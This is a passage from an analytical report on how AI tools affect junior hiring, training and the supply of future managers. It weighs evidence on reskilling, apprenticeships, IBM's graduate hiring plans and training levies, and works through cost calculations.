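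Someone also has to be accountable for the work. A client who loses money on a bad tax return wants to hold a person or a firm responsible, and an AI tool has no licence that can be revoked. But accountability doesn't require as many experienced people as there are now. One accountant could sign for work that used to occupy five, if she can check it fast enough.

The accounting firm's need for senior staff depends on how much checking the AI tool requires. A senior accountant spent four hours a week supervising a trainee and would spend ten checking the AI tool that replaced the trainee. If the firm replaces ten trainees, it needs 60 more hours of senior time a week, or one and a half extra senior accountants, just as it stops training new ones. If better tools reduce the checking to one hour a week per trainee replaced, it needs 30 fewer hours than it did with the trainees. Lovett accepts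 that the argument changes if AI becomes reliable enough to work without human oversight.

Up to mid-2026, employment of experienced people in AI-exposed occupations was still growing, though the German managers in Rost and Stephany's survey leaned towards expecting AI to reduce their hiring of such people. Six years is a long time to forecast in this field, since ChatGPT is only four years old. A firm planning its 2026 intake can't know whether it will need 20 new managers from that group, 13, or more than 20 because people have to check the AI's work.

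## What employers can do and how well it works

Employers can't know how many managers they will need in 2032, but they still have to decide whom to hire and train now. Researchers have tested some kinds of reskilling, with mixed results. For most other responses there are only company announcements, surveys and proposals, so employers have to judge them largely by which part of the problem they address and what they cost.

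### Reskilling existing staff

Reskilling, Zywave's main advice, could reduce both overstaffing and the shortage of AI-capable workers. The insurer with three claims handlers too many could teach them to check the AI tool's decisions and handle the disputed ones. But retraining them doesn't replace the beginners the insurer has stopped hiring, and it helps the entry-level pipeline only if some of the retrained staff are potential managers.

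Suppose a week's course costs $1,000 in fees and takes 40 hours of an employee's time, worth $40 an hour. To pay for itself over 50 working weeks, the course has to save her more than 1.3 hours a week, after checking:

$2,600 ÷ (50 × $40) = 1.3

That looks easy, but the employer also has to find a use for the hours.

Many employers already retrain workers. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey found that 35% of New York-area service firms that use AI were retraining workers, up from 24% a year earlier, according to Briefly's *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI*. Few employers can know whether retraining works, because they train everyone who needs it and have no untrained group for comparison.

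*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 office staff at the clothing retailer Gap during a one-day training event. Half received standard training in Microsoft's Copilot, while the other half learned to treat it as a "thought partner" by giving it context and arguing with its answers. Everyone then used Copilot to write a response to concerns about AI at Gap.

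The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 points out of 20 and the standard group 17.3, a difference that could easily be chance. More of the thought-partner documents got full marks, 77% against 62%, but more than half of that group never handed in a document, compared with 37% of the standard group. Counting everyone, 67 of the 194 people with thought-partner training produced a perfect document, as did 76 of the 194 with standard training. The thought-partner training may have helped those who finished, or the weaker writers in that group may have dropped out.

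An earlier exercise that day went worse. Pairs in one group had to discuss a plan on a video call and have Copilot draft it from the transcript, while other pairs worked as they liked. The pairs with the fixed procedure scored 10.7 out of 22, against 15.6 for the rest, and many couldn't connect to their partners. An employer might conclude that it shouldn't prescribe how people use AI together, or only that it should test the video link first. The two groups also worked at different times of day, and the AI model that marked the documents tended to give longer ones higher marks. All five researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, so they had little commercial reason to want such weak results.

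Both groups had some training, so the experiment can't show whether training is better than none. *Moving Laggards*, a trial at the Spanish bank BBVA, may come closer. It tests specialised AI training and reminder emails, and was due to end in October 2026. The researchers who registered it include staff of BBVA and OpenAI. The trial focuses mainly on how much people use AI, though, and more use doesn't necessarily mean more or better work.

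The content of training may matter more than its length. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a randomised study of a short self-directed course, links the gains to how well people write prompts and check the answers. A course that covers only how to operate the tool would not teach people to check its answers.

AI can also help train people in their existing jobs. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (2025) examined a company that used an AI tool to give call-centre agents feedback and guide their training. The company introduced the tool in stages, so agents who had it could be compared with those who didn't yet. Calls became 10% shorter, with a larger effect for newer staff, and customers were slightly more satisfied. This is some of the best evidence for training that involves AI. But if the number of calls doesn't grow, successful training can add to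 overstaffing, because 18 people could handle the calls that used to take 20.

### What public retraining records show

There are larger datasets on publicly funded retraining in the United States. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who were trained under a federal programme with similar people who got only help with their job search. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024.

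A training voucher under the programme costs about $2,500, judging by the totals in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026). The extra earnings could cover that within a quarter, but the figure excludes the trainee's own time, and people who choose training may be more determined than those who don't.

Hyman and colleagues found that most of the gain came from moving into jobs less exposed to AI. This helps the worker but is of limited use to the insurer. If a claims handler retrains as a nurse, the insurer has one fewer surplus employee but no more AI-capable ones. Jacobs and Canedy report that the same research found a wage penalty for people who aimed for AI-intensive jobs, so training for those jobs seems to have paid less well.

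Jacobs and Canedy's own results are less encouraging. They scored 23 million periods of participation in the programme from −1 to 1, according to whether the person ended up with better pay and less routine work. The average was 0.05, barely above no change, and 27% of participants went back to the same occupation. The true results were probably worse, because the score leaves out people who didn't find work.

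The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5% of Jacobs and Canedy's participants received retraining, while Hyman and colleagues looked specifically at participants who did. Jacobs and Canedy also measured routine work, which older software could automate, rather than exposure to AI. Neither study closely matches an employer's own staff, because 84% of the programme's participants were unemployed when they joined.

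Employers can avoid some of these difficulties by moving people to jobs they already know something about. In a survey for the staffing company Adecco, 73% of HR leaders whose organisations track rehiring costs said it cost more to dismiss people and hire others than to redeploy staff (Ni, in *AI is speeding workforce turnover*). Adecco sells services for both, and the survey collected opinions rather than financial records. Still, someone who knows the insurer's policies and customers has less to learn than an outsider.

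Reskilled staff may attract outside offers, but the retention calculation shows that a raise for all of them would rarely be worth the cost. IBM ties some pay to learning instead. Its HR chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, told an IBM-backed interview series that the company rewards people for skill development (Knight, 2026, *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy*). This could help keep the people who learn most, if the employer can tell who has gained a skill from who has only earned a certificate.

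### Redesigning junior jobs

If AI takes over a junior's routine tasks, an employer can give her work that teaches judgment, such as meeting clients or checking the AI's output. This gives the employer a reason to choose a junior over a tool, because she would be doing something the tool can't. It could also help maintain the supply of experienced staff.

Junior work is already changing, sometimes in less helpful ways. *AI and the future of entry-level work* (Humphries, Brown and Plasschaert, 2026) describes a PwC and World Economic Forum study that drew on more than 9,000 entry-level workers in 48 countries. About 45% reported spending more time working because of AI, and 28% thought that half or fewer of their current skills would still be relevant in three years. The skills required had changed about 2.2 times as much in the entry-level occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

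These figures are partly workers' own impressions, and 9,000 people across 48 countries averages only about 190 per country. But the 45% is a problem for any plan that expects AI to free juniors for learning. An employer that wants juniors to sit in on client meetings probably has to schedule the time, or other work will fill it.

IBM gives the most detailed example of redesigning entry-level jobs. LaMoreaux said that AI can do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, and that the company has to rewrite them (Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). Its junior programmers now spend less time on routine code and more with customers, and its junior HR staff step in when a chatbot fails, rather than answering every question themselves (Fore's *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*, 2026).

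IBM's chatbot resolves about 94% of routine HR requests, leaving about 60 in every 1,000 for people. These are likely to be the hardest. A new recruit who would once have learned on questions about holiday allowance now starts with a dispute about sick pay. She may learn faster, but she needs help, so redesigning junior jobs mainly requires senior staff's time.

Employers can also redesign junior jobs to require senior skills. PwC found that the entry-level roles most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require senior skills such as leadership, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI is squeezing entry-level jobs, and future leaders with them*. This kind of redesign doesn't help train future senior staff if the jobs require judgment that beginners could only have gained in an earlier job.

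Wilson's article is mainly about a survey by Talogy, in which 78% of 207 HR and recruitment specialists worried about losing leadership skills in the long term as AI takes over junior tasks. Talogy argues that teaching people to work with AI tools isn't enough, and that employers should develop critical thinking, adaptability and collaboration from the start of a career. Talogy sells assessments and leadership development, so it benefits if employers agree. The survey measures worry, so it doesn't show that leadership skills have declined or that Talogy's approach would improve them. The argument is still plausible, because courses in Copilot don't teach skills such as telling a colleague that his work isn't good enough.

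Employers and staff may disagree about which skills staff should learn. IBM (2026) found that 71% of HR chiefs consider supervising, validating and overriding AI output the most essential skill, while 29% of employees rank judgment as important. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, but the results suggest that juniors won't necessarily choose the training their managers want for them.

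How juniors use AI could matter as much as their job description. In Contractor and Reyes' *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with AI and some without, then took tests without it. Those who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

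Shen and Tamkin's programmers, by contrast, learned less with AI. The students seem to have used the time they saved on writing to read and search for information, but a programmer who pastes in finished code has no such reason to read. In both experiments, complementary use was better for learning. But people largely chose how to use AI, so it isn't certain that a manager could get the same result by ordering everyone to use it as a tutor.

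A law firm could try this cheaply. In the dental clinic deal, the first-year lawyer could read 30 of the 300 leases before seeing the AI's list of risks, then compare it with her own. At half an hour per lease and about $219 an hour for her time, this would cost the firm roughly $3,300. She would practise on real leases, and the partner would find out how often the AI misses a risk.

### Supervised programmes on the model of medical residency

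In *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, proposes a larger change, in which law firms and consultancies would hire graduates mainly to train them. A junior lawyer would watch negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and gradually lead cases, while a mentor discussed her decisions with her. Medical Economics (2026) attributes the strength of medical training to the same features, namely repeated cases, feedback and responsibility that grows with skill.

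This would replace the practice that routine work used to provide, but it makes the problem of paying for it worse. In the earlier law firm example, the first-year lawyer billed 1,600 hours before AI and 1,200 afterwards. Suppose she bills only 800 in a residency, with the same pay and the same amount of the partner's time:

$400,000 billed − $350,000 employment costs − $360,000 partner's time = −$310,000

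Three years of the residency would cost $930,000. A fully trained lawyer was worth $500,000 to the firm in that example, so the firm would lose $430,000 even if she never left. It would break even if the residency trained her in about 19 months. Kinder says hospitals use residencies to develop expertise quickly, but American medical residencies generally last three to seven years.

The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it looks, because residents examine and treat patients from the beginning and so do much useful work for the hospital. A graduate watching a negotiation produces nothing the client will pay for. This training model probably suits jobs where beginners can do real work under supervision, such as an insurance adjuster visiting flooded houses, better than jobs where they would mostly watch.

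American taxpayers subsidise medical residencies through Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Kinder doesn't want them to do the same for lawyers and consultants. She suggests a fund supported by firms that automate entry-level roles, with help from foundations. This is only a proposal, so there are no results yet.

### Keeping a minimum junior intake

A simpler response is to set the number of beginners the firm will hire each year and protect that number from budget cuts. This gives department heads, whose budgets cover only one year, less say over whether to hire a junior or use an AI tool. In Carsen's *Beware the AI Job-Cutting Trap* (2026), the HR consultant Jennifer McClure similarly advises employers to consider what a role contributes to the leadership pipeline before they cut it.

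A firm can use the promotion calculation to set its minimum number of junior hires. A firm that needs 20 new managers after six years, and loses 12% of its juniors a year, has to hire about 43 juniors if all of them could manage and 86 if only half could. Each trainee costs $36,500 more than an AI tool, so the higher minimum costs almost $1.6 million a year more than the lower one. A firm should therefore check how many of its past recruits became good managers before it sets the minimum.

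Nagle (2025), in *Our research shows it's a profound strategic error to cut entry-level jobs*, gives a near-term reason to hire juniors, arguing that they are likely to get the best results from AI. The customer service research supports this, since novices gained the most. But according to Wilson, Gartner found that 73% of the employees who use AI most productively are managers or executives, though managers may just have better tools and more freedom to use them. An employer would need to look at its own staff to know who gets the best results.

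### IBM and other companies that hire more juniors

In February 2026, LaMoreaux announced that IBM would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. Like Zywave, she argued that cutting junior hiring would lead to a shortage of mid-level managers.

IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the US but declined to say how many people it would hire, so the size of the increase is unclear (Constantz, 2026, *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era*). The company had also announced thousands of job cuts in late 2025, and said its US headcount would stay roughly flat after the cuts and new hiring. IBM may therefore be partly replacing experienced staff with cheaper beginners.

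IBM seems to be going ahead with its plan even though its shares fell about 25% in July after weak preliminary results. People Matters' *IBM CHRO announces 3x entry-level hiring after $70 billion market value loss* reported this, but it relied on another magazine, and the LaMoreaux remarks it gave dates for were made before the shares fell.

In November, Thomas Kovsted, who runs IBM in Denmark, said that the great majority of the people the company was hiring were fairly recent graduates, according to Computerworld's *IBM "er gået fuldstændig mod strømmen," siger direktør Thomas Kovsted* (2026). This is the latest sign that IBM has kept to its policy, but it doesn't confirm the tripling. If a company hires 500 graduates every year but cuts its experienced hires from 500 to 50, graduates go from half of its recruits to 91% without the company hiring any more of them. IBM hasn't published a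 count that would show whether the tripling happened.

Other companies have also announced increases in graduate hiring. The consultancy Capgemini has increased its American university hiring tenfold, according to *Why One Consulting Giant Increased Graduate Hiring Tenfold* (Lorica, 2026). Dropbox planned to expand its internships and graduate programmes by 25%. The head of Cognizant said in 2025 that it was hiring more graduates than ever, and he expects a company with more junior staff and a shorter path to expertise.

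IBM, Capgemini and Cognizant all sell technology services, so they can charge clients for what a graduate with AI produces. They also want those clients to believe that people and AI work well together. Capgemini's Ted Levine told Lorica about a shift from billing by the hour to charging for outcomes, which could make juniors easier to afford. When AI shortens a fixed-price job, the firm keeps the saving and can spend some of it on training, whereas a law firm that bills by the hour loses the income. These companies show that AI doesn't force every employer to cut its intake, but an accounting firm with different clients may not be able to copy them.

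### Sharing the cost of training

The example of the two law firms showed that no single firm can solve the poaching problem by training more people. A joint scheme could help if both firms paid in before they knew who would hire the graduates.

Governments can require employers to fund training. Britain charges larger employers a payroll levy, which they can recover only by spending it on approved training. The levy is 0.5% of an employer's annual wage bill above £3 million, so an employer with a £10 million wage bill pays £35,000 a year. Kinder cites the levy as a model for her fund.

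Her fund would charge firms for automating junior roles, so somebody would have to decide which jobs AI had eliminated. Employers and unions can disagree about that even for 12 positions, as the dispute over Montefiore's nurses shows. A payroll levy avoids that argument but slightly rewards automation, because an employer that replaces £1 million of payroll with AI pays £5,000 less. Employers can also spend much of the levy money on training existing staff, which does little for people looking for a first job.

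The evidence for apprenticeships is better. Jacobs and Canedy found that employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, had the best results of any training in the American records. Apprentices have a job while they learn, and the employer teaches the skills it needs. But employers choose whom to take on, so the good results may be partly due to the people they chose. Apprenticeships made up just 2% of the training in 2023–24, and the results might not hold if many more people took part.

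Some employers use repayment agreements, under which a trainee who leaves before a certain date owes part of the cost of her training. If an insurer pays $10,000 for a course and reduces the debt evenly over two years, a claims handler who leaves after one year owes $5,000. In theory this solves Becker's problem of trainees who can't afford to pay for training, because the trainee owes nothing while she stays and a rival that hires her can pay the debt.

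The main objection is that training debt can keep people in bad jobs. An employee who owes $5,000 may put up with a bully or a pay freeze, and her employer has less reason to fix either problem. The employer also decides what the training is worth, and may charge for training on its own systems that no other firm would value. With AI courses, an employee could also still owe money for learning a tool that a better one has already replaced. Since January 2026, California has banned most new agreements of this kind, with exceptions that include approved apprenticeships.

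A repayment agreement is easier to defend if it covers only a qualification that other employers recognise, and if the employer cancels the debt when it dismisses the trainee. Even then, it can cover only a small part of the cost. The accounting firm's trainee costs $73,000 more than the AI tool over two years, and few graduates would or should agree to repay that much.

### Measures an employer can track

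An employer can notice most of these problems before it runs out of managers, and it already has most of the records it needs. One bad year is weak evidence of a problem when the group is small. If a firm has 12 AI-capable employees, one resignation changes their yearly departure rate by more than 8 percentage points. The warning signs below are rules of thumb, and nobody has tested how well they predict a shortage.

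| Measure | How to count it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Junior intake by function | Beginners hired each year in each department, compared with the managers it expects to need | The company's total looks steady, but one department has hired almost nobody for two years |
| Internal promotion rate | Share of first management posts filled from inside, and suitable candidates for each post | More posts go to outsiders, or insiders still get them but with only one suitable candidate each time |
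| Departures of AI-capable staff | Their yearly resignation rate, compared with that of colleagues in the same jobs | They leave more often than their colleagues for two years running, especially for competitors |
| Time seniors spend checking AI output | Hours a week, from a two-week sample each quarter, and the errors they find | Hours rise faster than the amount of work, or fall while clients find more of the errors |
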